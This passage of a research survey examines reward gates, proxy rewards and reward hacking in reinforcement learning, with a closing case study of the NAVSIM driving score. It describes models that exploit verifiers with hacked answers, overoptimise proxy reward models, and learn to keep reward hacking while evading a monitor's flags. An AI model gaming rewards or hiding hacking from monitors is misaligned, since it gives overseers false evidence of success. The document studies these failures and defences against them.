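The share of answers that the reviewers considered clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair. This is good evidence that the training method as a whole works, because the reviewers did not use the rules that determined the reward.

The results are much weaker evidence for multiplication, because even the controlled pair of models differed in several ways. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion model studied examples with three kinds of response (a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives), while the older method taught only compliance and refusal. During reinforcement learning, its safety score judged the content of the answer instead of whether the model had been right to refuse. Its helpfulness score gave credit for constructive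 alternatives, so a safe answer to a dangerous request could earn a high reward. Any of these changes could have produced much of the improvement even if the two scores had been combined in a weighted sum. To isolate the effect of multiplication, OpenAI would have to train two models with the same examples and the same two scores, and change only how the scores are combined.

### Gates that require a correct answer

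Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, changed only the gate. They trained models on mathematics problems whose last part asks for a proof of a stated claim. A model can make a bad proof look good by copying the claim and padding it with invalid steps, so Tu and colleagues give a wrong proof zero. A correct proof earns

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)

where p is a judge's score from 1 to 5 for the quality of the reasoning. A correct proof therefore earns between 0.7 and 1.

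They compared this hard gate with a soft gate, which gives a wrong proof some credit for its reasoning, and with a plain sum of the two scores. The model trained with the hard gate solved 21 of the 46 test problems (45.65 per cent), compared with 19 (41.30 per cent) for the soft gate and 18 (39.13 per cent) for the sum. Three training runs with the hard gate and different random seeds solved between 20 and 22. The order is consistent with gates helping, but a gap of two or three problems could easily change with a new set of problems.

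Tu and colleagues also report a "reward-hacking rate", the share of wrong proofs that receive a reasoning score of 3 or more. It was 34.2 per cent with the plain sum, 18.7 per cent with the soft gate and 0.0 per cent with the hard gate. The zero probably follows from the definition of the hard gate, which gives every wrong proof a reward of zero, however convincing it looks. The judge's instructions still allow a score of 3 for a wrong proof, and multiplying that score by zero doesn't make the proof less misleading to a reader. The accuracy figures are a better test, because the gate does not fix them in advance.

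A language model judges whether each answer is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. Two of the researchers checked 20 randomly chosen answers without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on 19.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) recommends the same kind of gate, based on training runs on one or a few graphics processors. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The guide also gives a reason to be cautious about small tests like the one in *H2R*, because the ranking from one evaluation changed when Verma increased the sample from 36 to 500.

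Verma's sequence of steps deals with the problem of a gate that the model almost never passes. The designer first fine-tunes the model on examples, then gives partial credit if the reward is stuck at zero, and adds the correctness gate once the model has started to exploit a reward with several parts. A designer who starts with the gate may see no learning and wrongly conclude that the task is too hard for the model.

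Tu and colleagues also made success more likely by showing the model, during training, correct solutions to the two earlier parts of each problem. They removed these hints for the test. The model trained with hints solved 45.65 per cent of the test problems, compared with 30.43 per cent for one trained without them. The difference was seven problems, more than twice the difference between the hard gate and the plain sum.

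### Multiplying by a length factor

Language models often learn to write longer answers than they need, because reward models tend to favour length or because extra reasoning slightly improves the chance of a correct answer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, discourage this by multiplying the task score R by a factor

S = 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

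where the average covers the group of answers to the same request. With α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75 per cent of its score and one twice as long keeps 60 per cent. S never reaches zero, so long answers lose reward gradually. The factor does resemble a gate in one respect, because a wrong answer with R = 0 gains nothing by being short.

The usual alternative adds a length term to the score, giving R + λS. Li and colleagues found that this reduced the task score at every value of λ they tried, because the model quickly learned to write very short answers. Their analysis of group-based training helps to explain why a smaller λ doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong. The rewards then differ only through λS, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels λ:

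advantage = λ(S − average S) / (λ × standard deviation of S)

When every answer in a group is wrong, training encourages the shortest answer as strongly with a small λ as with a large one. If the score is R × S, all of these answers get zero and the group has no effect on training.

The same calculation gives a reason to prefer a product for safety. Suppose every answer in a group is a severe violation with a safety score of 0. In a weighted sum, the rewards then differ only in helpfulness, and the weights cancel as λ does above. Training therefore encourages the most helpful violation, however heavily the designer weighted safety. With a product, every answer scores zero, so training neither teaches the model to avoid the violation nor makes the violation more helpful.

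The table compares ordinary training with training on the multiplied reward. The figures in brackets are average answer lengths in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Test and model | Before training | Ordinary reward | Reward × length factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics, 7B model | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| LiveCodeBench programming, 7B model | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
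| Arena-Hard conversation, 8B model | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |

The length factor substantially shortened the answers in all three cases. The programming score was the only one that fell, and the drop was small. However, the result depends on α. At α = 1, the answers became much shorter, but the model improved less at mathematics.

Li and colleagues also tested a sharp threshold, which applies a length penalty only to answers whose task score is high enough. If every answer is either right or wrong, this is equivalent to multiplying. The two designs differ in conversation, where a reward model gives scores anywhere between 0 and 1. Every threshold they tried led to a lower task score than ordinary training, and the answers became shorter than those of the untrained model.

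They blame the sudden jump in reward at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1. An answer that scores 0.49 keeps its full score, but one that scores 0.55 drops to 0.45, so the better answer earns less. The penalty in their conversation training may have been much smaller, since the α they list for it takes only about 0.1 per cent off the score of an answer of average length, so the jump may not be the whole explanation. A safety gate also has a jump, but an answer that crosses its threshold gains reward instead of losing it, so the failure of these thresholds is not direct evidence against a gate that sets the reward for unsafe answers to zero.

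## Optimising against a gate that sometimes errs

Suppose one candidate in a thousand is a false pass. A designer who takes a candidate at random gets a false pass 0.1 per cent of the time. Many systems instead generate n candidates and keep the one with the highest reward, a method that engineers call best-of-n sampling. If every false pass outscores every honest candidate, the winner is a false pass whenever the batch contains at least one. The chance of this is

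1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>

The grocery robot with no rear sensor could fit this description, because reversing through a crowd is faster than waiting for a gap.

The table also shows what the designer gets, assuming that honest candidates' task scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a false pass scores just above 1 but is worth nothing to the designer.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is a false pass | Average measured reward | Average true value |
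|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The gate is equally accurate in every row, but an error rate measured on random outputs applies only to the first row. Up to 31 candidates, a larger batch helps mostly by including better honest candidates. Beyond that, the growing chance of a false pass outweighs the improvement. The measured reward never falls, so it does not show when the true value starts to fall.

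The result depends on false passes having higher task scores than honest passes. If both had the same score distribution, the winner would be a false pass 0.1 per cent of the time for any n. But in a large batch, even a small advantage makes a false pass much more likely to win. If false passes have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.1, one wins about 9 per cent of the time with 1,000 candidates and 37 per cent with 5,000. Designers usually add a gate because breaking the condition helps with the task, so false passes probably tend to score well.

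Best-of-n sampling leaves the system itself unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning can also make false passes more common among the candidates.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether raising one reward can lower another. Let J<sub>1</sub>(π) and J<sub>2</sub>(π) be the expected rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

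J<sub>1</sub>(π) < J<sub>1</sub>(π′) and J<sub>2</sub>(π) > J<sub>2</sub>(π′)

A proxy reward J<sub>1</sub> and a true reward J<sub>2</sub> are an unhackable pair on a set of policies if no switch from one policy π in the set to another policy π′ raises J<sub>1</sub> while lowering J<sub>2</sub>.

In one of their examples, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses the true order of two choices. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

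A pair of rewards is trivially unhackable if both rank all policies identically or if one gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues prove that there are no other unhackable pairs if the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it contains some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different. The set of all policies qualifies. So does the set of policies that score within a fixed margin of the best, so excluding bad policies doesn't make any other pair unhackable. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a Markov reward. A whole-trip gate meets the Markov assumption if the robot's state records everything the reward depends on, including past collisions.

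Random choices help explain why the result is so strict. Suppose the grocery robot has three options, and its sensor wrongly registers the jolts on a cobbled route as a collision on one trip in three.

| Option | Gated reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth route | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cobbled route | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 |

The gated reward ranks the options correctly. But a robot that takes the smooth route on a random 70 per cent of days, and stays in the depot on the rest, averages 0.7 in both gated reward and true value. The cobbled route has a lower gated reward (0.6) but a higher true value (0.9), so the pair of measures is hackable.

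This pair would probably do little harm in practice, since the best policy under the gated reward is also the best under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. If the base policy picks one candidate at random, choosing the best of 1,000 in the first table counts as hacking, because the true value falls from 0.50 to 0.37. Choosing the best of 100 does not count as hacking, although the true value is already past its peak.

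The theorem also has an exception for finite sets of policies, where Skalse and colleagues show that every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on a single line. The exception covers a robot that always makes the same choice in the same situation. It is less reassuring for language models, which choose words at random with probabilities that training can adjust by any small amount.

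### Measuring the rise and fall

Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy can mislead, but not how much optimisation that takes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for reward models of the kind trained on people's preferences between answers. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then selected or trained for answers that the proxy scored highly, and checked how the gold model scored those answers.

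They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the optimised and original models give to each answer. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats for 100 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed two simple formulas:

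- best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and halving β doubles the peak score. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

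Larger proxy models and more training data generally gave higher gold scores, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same change in score, so a divergence limit that suits one method may not suit the other. Penalising divergence during training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

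Ordinary noise can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then adds half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must be involved. False passes that cluster at the top of the ranking, as in the first table, would produce such a fall.

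These experiments used GPT-3 models, and later work has extended them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem.

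Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, for which the 2022 study had found no clean rule. With M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, the gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Allowing more divergence than about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no further gain and risks over-optimising. More data raises the ceiling on the gain very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the ceiling by only 41 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

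Both studies concern scores that vary smoothly, so their formulas may not hold for a gate that jumps between 0 and 1. In the first table, the peak depends on how common false passes are and how well they score.

### Extreme errors and a bounded gate

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep a model close to one they already trust. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty does not protect against reward errors with heavy tails, meaning errors whose extreme values are rare but still much more common than under a normal distribution.

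A calculation shows why the penalty can fail. Suppose the chance that an answer's reward is too high by more than t is 1/t². One answer in 100 million then has an error above 10,000. A policy that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 100 or more. Its divergence from the original is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.00000001) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.13 nats

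If the policy instead gives answers with errors above a million in 0.1 per cent of cases, it gains at least ten times as much reward, and the divergence falls to 0.02 nats. Making larger and larger errors less and less often in this way can make the reward arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small. The true value hardly improves, because hardly any answers have changed.

The penalty works much better if errors are normally distributed. In that case, a divergence of K nats can raise an average by at most √(2K) standard deviations, by the argument that Aouad and colleagues use for normally distributed rewards. A gain of 100 standard deviations would therefore require a divergence of at least 5,000 nats.

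A gate can't produce such extreme errors by itself, because its value lies between 0 and 1 and so can't be off by more than 1. If the task score also lies between 0 and 1, as in OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety, the reward can't exceed 1 either. Extreme errors must therefore come from a task score that has no limit. For example, the grocery chain might count deliveries with software that occasionally records a single trip as a million deliveries.

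The gate might still block some answers with extreme errors, but this helps surprisingly little. If it blocks 95 per cent of them, the errors in the remaining 5 per cent still have a heavy tail. Giving these remaining answers 1 per cent of the probability takes 0.16 nats instead of 0.13, an increase of 0.01 × log 20, or 0.03 nats. Capping the task score removes the extreme errors altogether.

Capping the reward does not stop ordinary false passes from becoming more common. If 0.1 per cent of a model's answers are false passes at the start, the KL divergence between that model and one that gives only false passes can be as small as log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A cap on the reward also does not limit how much harm a false pass does.

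With a bounded reward, however, a strong enough penalty on divergence from the reference model gives some protection. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a reward of 0 or 1. If training starts from the reference model, which passes the check at a rate p, a penalty with weight b keeps the divergence K at or below (1 − p)/b. The rate of false passes then stays within √(K/2) of its starting value. For p = 2/3 and b = 10, it can rise by at most 13 percentage points. For the same p and b = 0.1, the bound exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing. The penalty also restrains improvement, because it measures how far the model has moved, not whether its answers got better or worse.

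### How accepted errors spread

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. This is a gated reward whose task score is always 1. Moya and colleagues divide the answers into three groups. Correct answers do the task and pass, hacked answers pass without doing the task, and rejected answers fail the check. A hacked answer is thus any false pass, deliberate or not. The analysis assumes no false blocks, so every answer that does the task passes.

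Let p be the share of answers that pass and q the share of passing answers that are hacked. Then

correct answers = p × (1 − q)

hacked answers = p × q

The average reward is simply p, so replacing correct answers with hacked ones leaves it unchanged. Suppose training raises p from 60 to 80 per cent. If q rises from 10 to 20 per cent, correct answers still increase, from 54 to 64 per cent of the total. If q rises from 10 to 40 per cent, they fall to 48 per cent. At any moment in training, correctness falls if

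p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as hacked answers replace correct ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers pass.

Training changes q even though correct and hacked answers earn the same reward. All of a model's answers depend on the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), so an update that makes one answer more likely also affects others. If a designer instead picked a passing answer at random from a batch, q would stay the same on average.

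For each group, let s be the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. With G for correct, H for hacked and N for rejected, and all three groups present, the hacked share grows exactly when

(s<sub>H</sub> − s<sub>G</sub>) · (s<sub>G</sub> − s<sub>N</sub>) + q × |s<sub>H</sub> − s<sub>G</sub>|² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour hacked answers even more. In programming, correct patches might match the tests' expected output format more closely than rejected ones, and hacked patches, written only to satisfy the tests, might match it more closely still. Learning the format would then favour hacked patches most. If correct patches differ from rejected ones mainly in careful reasoning, which hacked patches lack, leakage is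 negative and holds the hacked share down.

The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Hacked answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share. In the simplest case, with one answer of each kind, each with its own parameter, the hacked share grows if and only if the hacked answer is already more likely than the correct one.

### Errors that training overcomes

Moya and colleagues tested the condition on an artificial problem small enough to calculate every probability exactly. The problem has eight prompts, each with 16 correct, 16 hacked and 16 rejected answers. Two-thirds of the model's answers passed at the start. Leakage was −1 and hack bias was 4q, so theory predicts that the hacked share will grow at first if it is above 0.25.

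| Hacked share at the start | Leakage plus hack bias at the start | Correctness as the reward rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | Rises throughout |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | Falls throughout |

In the first case, one in ten passing answers was wrong and still earned full reward, but training improved correctness anyway. An imperfect gate can therefore be worth training on. The second case is more awkward for a designer because an early check on correctness would have shown an improvement. A small neural network showed the same pattern for all three starting shares.

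The threshold of 0.25 is specific to this problem. The researchers kept the starting share at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected answers. Correctness rose briefly and then fell when this made leakage +1, but rose together with reward throughout the experiment when it made leakage −3. The gate's error rate before training is therefore not enough to predict whether training on it will help.

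The choice of check also mattered in experiments on more realistic tasks. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A larger model judged which answers exploited the reward. The simplest reward depended only on the form of an answer and favoured refusals. A second also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for visual evidence.

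| Reward | Hacking rate, 2-billion-parameter model | Hacking rate, 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer only | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Form and reference answer | 25.5% | 11.9% |

With the third reward, the smaller model's rate rose from 25.5 to 27.7 per cent. The keyword check made the problem worse because a model could mention objects without using the image. In a separate test on charts, using a model to judge the evidence, instead of a keyword check, reduced hacking.

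Yao and colleagues also looked separately at answers that earned more reward than the starting model's answers to the same questions. In several settings, hacking was more common among these than among all answers, so the gains in reward came disproportionately from answers that exploited the reward. The judge was a model, so the exact rates depend on its accuracy.

### Why the training record does not show the errors

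Moya and colleagues prove that there is no general guarantee that a developer can detect hacked answers from the records of a training run, even if those records include every prompt, answer, reward and parameter update.

The proof compares a possible world where every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so a training run with the same random choices makes the same updates and leaves the same record. An alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in both. If it detects hacking in 80 per cent of runs in the second world, it also raises a false alarm in 80 per cent of runs in the first.

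Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, the record of which answers the gate accepted doesn't show which ones. Suppose some accepted answers are correct and the rest are hacked. If every correct one were hacked instead, and every hacked one correct, the record would be the same. Any guess about a particular accepted answer that is right in the first case would therefore be wrong in the second.

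The same exchange of labels shows that no training method using only the record can be guaranteed to make hacked answers less common without also making correct ones less common. If a method did so under the original labels, the same updates would make correct answers less common after the exchange. This limit applies to a KL penalty, which depends only on the model, the reference and the rewards.

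These results concern guarantees that cover every possible labelling of the accepted answers. A programmer who knows what a patch is for can tell that something is wrong when it contains file names copied from the test. Such knowledge, unlike more rewards from the same verifier, rules out some labellings. The proof no longer applies if the labellings it compares are among those ruled out.

### What audits add

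An audit establishes whether an accepted answer is correct. The simplest way to use audits is to adjust the model so that the hacked answers they find become less likely. But correct answers depend on the same parameters, so the adjustment can make correct answers less likely too.

Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the adjustment that would change how many answers pass. Passing answers are either correct or hacked, so whatever probability the remaining adjustment takes from hacked answers must go to correct ones. This holds exactly only for an infinitesimal update, and real updates have a finite size and rely on estimates from samples.

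The method also limits the hacked share during training. At training time t, the share is at most

q(0) × e<sup>−λκt</sup> + D/(4λκ) × (1 − e<sup>−λκt</sup>)

Here q(0) is the starting share, λ is the strength of the adjustment, κ measures how effectively it acts on hacked answers, and D is the greatest pressure towards hacking from the verifier's reward. The first part fades with time, but the second remains for as long as the pressure does. If D is 1 and λκ is 5, the second part never exceeds 0.05. The guarantee holds only if audits cover every hacked answer the model gives and the adjustment remains effective throughout.

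The researchers also tried audits on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the right last pair and at least one earlier mistake, so copying the hint produced a hacked answer. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples of correct, hacked and rejected answers. The table gives results on test prompts, averaged over five training runs.

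| Training | Correct answers | Hacked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier's reward only | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Training on the verifier's reward alone appeared to succeed, because the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took only 72 audits per run and worked nearly as well as auditing all of them. Every accepted answer was equally likely to be audited, so no kind of hacked answer could always escape auditing.

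The simpler adjustment eventually worked just as well, reaching 98.4 per cent correct with full audits and 96.1 per cent with a quarter. The more elaborate version mainly helped early on. After five of the 20 rounds, it was 85.0 per cent correct on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6 per cent for the simpler one. Having the audit labels therefore mattered more than exactly how they were used.

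Audits were especially likely to succeed here because hacked answers were common from the start. If only one accepted answer in a thousand were hacked, 300 random audits would have a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one. Auditing the answers with the highest task scores first would improve the odds if false passes tend to score well.

The audits in these experiments were also never wrong. An automated monitor is cheaper than an audit but can be wrong. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that penalising the outputs a monitor flags can teach a model to keep reward hacking without being flagged.

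## A worked case: a driving score that drops to zero after a crash

Researchers built the NAVSIM driving score to compare planners, the programs that decide where a self-driving car goes next. Some developers now also use it to train planners. Three studies from 2026 examine how well a high score indicates good driving.

### How NAVSIM scores four seconds of driving

A planner receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a direction such as "left", and returns a path for the next four seconds. NAVSIM simulates a car following this path while everyone else on the road moves exactly as in the original recording. It then computes

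score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the five items:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the whole car stays within lanes, intersections and parking areas, and 0 if any corner leaves them.
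- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car, continuing at its current speed and heading, would always be more than 0.9 seconds from a collision. Otherwise it is 0.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of the furthest the car could safely have gone. A rule-based planner called PDM-Closed supplies that estimate.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk (how fast acceleration changes) and similar quantities stay within limits based on human driving, and 0 otherwise.

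*NAVSIM* has to consider fault because the recorded road users can't brake or swerve. If the planner stops where the human driver kept going, the recorded car behind may drive into it. *NAVSIM* therefore ignores some collisions, such as those that happen while the simulated car is standing still. The car counts as at fault if it hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or makes contact on its side while in an intersection or across several lanes. Static objects get a half mark because the score distinguishes things like cones from "vulnerable" road users, which include vehicles.

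Suppose a path scores 0.9 on progress and 1 on everything else. Its weighted average is (5 + 4.5 + 2)/12 = 0.958. A collision changes the score as follows.

| What happens | NC | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 1 | 0.958 |
| A collision that is not the car's fault | 1 | 0.958 |
| The car hits a traffic cone | 0.5 | 0.479 |
| The car hits a pedestrian | 0 | 0 |

A real collision with a cone would usually score less than 0.479. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that NAVSIM multiplies progress by NC and DAC before comparing it with the safe maximum. This can halve the progress to 0.45 and reduce the score to 0.385. A car about to hit a cone would normally fail the time-to-collision test too, which lowers the score to 0.177.

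The gate covers crashes and leaving the road, but near misses count in the weighted sum, where progress can make up for them. A car that makes full progress with a near miss scores 7/12, or 0.583, the same as a car that keeps a safe distance and makes no progress.

### From one scene to a ranking

A planner's overall score is its average over many scenes. A planner that scores 0.92 in 99 per cent of scenes and zero in the other 1 per cent averages 0.911, so it outranks one that scores 0.90 in every scene and never crashes. On NAVSIM's standard test set of 12,146 scenes, the first planner would crash or leave the road about 121 times. It would keep its lead until its failure rate passed 2.2 per cent. The same trade of risk against reward applies to a single trip.

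Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list a similar pair of real planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. SafeDrive scores higher than DriveSuprim on avoiding collisions (99.5 against 98.6, on a scale of 0 to 100), staying on the road and time to collision. But DriveSuprim scores higher on progress (91.3 against 84.3) and overall (93.5 against 91.6).

Published tables usually give the average of each item, but *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting them into the formula. For a planner called UniAD, doing so gives 79.3 instead of its actual score of 83.4. A car that leaves the road also gets zero for progress, so the average progress already includes the failures, and the formula would count them again.

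### Version 2 and the human driver's violations

The second version of NAVSIM has two more gates, for driving in the right direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). It also scores lane keeping (LK) and replaces the comfort item with two others (HC and EC), one of which compares consecutive plans:

score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), version 2 also adds scenes in which the car starts shifted or rotated from its recorded position, so the planner faces situations outside its training data. These scenes are much harder. *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its planner scored 89.9 on the standard test scenes and 55.5 on the hard set, which was the leading result on that set in April 2026.

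Dauner and colleagues tried a traffic-light check for the first version but left it out because the recorded human drivers often appeared to run red lights when they had not. The dataset's creators had filled in some of the light states afterwards and got some of them wrong. Other checks also failed drivers wrongly. In the unfiltered recordings, human drivers failed the drivable-area test in 3 per cent of frames. Dauner and colleagues say that low human scores often came from simulating the car as larger than it was, or from errors in the recorded positions of other objects. For the first version, they removed every frame in which the human driver scored below 80.

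Version 2 instead uses a filter. If the human driver broke a rule in a scene, the planner gets full marks for that rule there, whatever it does. This prevents many false blocks and allows sensible exceptions, such as crossing into the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry. But it can create false passes. If the simulated outline of the human's car touched the kerb, a planner that drives along the pavement in the same scene gets full marks for staying on the road.

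NAVSIM's developers also corrected an error in the filter, so published version 2 scores come from two different evaluators. *VAULT* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gives results from both.

| Driver | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 90.3 | 94.5 |
| Vault | 88.3 | 91.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 85.5 | 87.5 |

Vault's driving is the same in both columns. DiffusionDriveV2 scores higher than its predecessor under the original evaluator but lower under the corrected one, so a comparison that mixes scores from the two evaluators can rank planners wrongly.

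### A planner that ignores traffic beats the human

In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 with two planners that receive no information about other road users. One drives straight ahead, and the other follows the route. Both should score worse than the recorded human driver, but both scored better with the software versions that the researchers installed from NAVSIM's documentation.

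| Driver | Score as installed | Score with the speed calculation replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores traffic, drives straight | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Ignores traffic, follows the route | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Recorded human | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 86.2 |

The problem began in the step that works out the car's speed from its planned positions. With certain versions of the underlying mathematics software, this step could give absurd results, in one case a starting speed of −491 metres per second for a car travelling at about 12.5. The simulated car then ended up kilometres from the road.

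The human driver's path went through the same calculation, so the human also appeared to have left the road in nearly every scene. The filter then gave every planner full marks for staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping to its lane. For the straight-driving planner, it changed 99.98 per cent of the drivable-area results from a fail to a pass. The collision and time-to-collision checks still worked, but a car kilometres away rarely collides with anything. The straight-driving planner failed the collision check in 4.9 per cent of scenes, compared with 10.7 per cent for the human.

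The filter hid the faulty speeds but didn't cause them. When Wei and colleagues kept the filter and used other software versions on a set of 450 scenes, the human scored 98.8 and the straight-driving planner 12.5. With the filter on, the faulty speeds produced scores in the 70s that looked normal. With it off, the human and the straight-driving planner both scored 0.00, and anyone would have seen that something was wrong.

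Wei and colleagues tested one software setup on one type of processor. They used only version 2's original scenes and did not test the combined score, which also includes the shifted scenes. Published results seldom list software versions, so it is unclear how many of those results the fault affected. Researchers can check their own setup with little effort by scoring a planner that ignores traffic and counting how often the filter turns a fail into a pass.

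### How well the score predicts interactive driving

NAVSIM calls the planner only once per scene, and other road users don't react to what the car does. Wang and colleagues at Bosch therefore compared its scores with results from Bench2Drive, a test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. In Bench2Drive, the planner drives the whole route and other road users react to it. Each route is scored with the same kind of formula as CARLA's main score. Eight of the 15 planners the team looked at had complete results on both tests.

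The two tests ranked these eight planners in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical order). An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human's, had a correlation of −0.36 with driving scores in a different group of seven planners, too few to distinguish that result from no relationship. NAVSIM's score was therefore a much better guide to interactive driving than the measure it was designed to improve on.

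Of the separate items, progress had the highest correlation with the Bench2Drive score, at 0.83, followed by drivable-area compliance (0.71), time to collision (0.59) and collisions (0.45). All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions. Their scores differed too little on this item to separate them well, so the low correlation doesn't show that collisions matter less. Leaving out SafeDrive alone would raise the collision correlation to about 0.67.

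SafeDrive had the best results on all three safety items, but it came third on NAVSIM's overall score and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to cautious driving, which they say was penalised for being too slow. This explanation is doubtful. In their own data, VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt made less progress than SafeDrive in NAVSIM and still beat it on Bench2Drive. Slow driving also doesn't lower the version of the Bench2Drive score used in the comparison, because it is reported separately.

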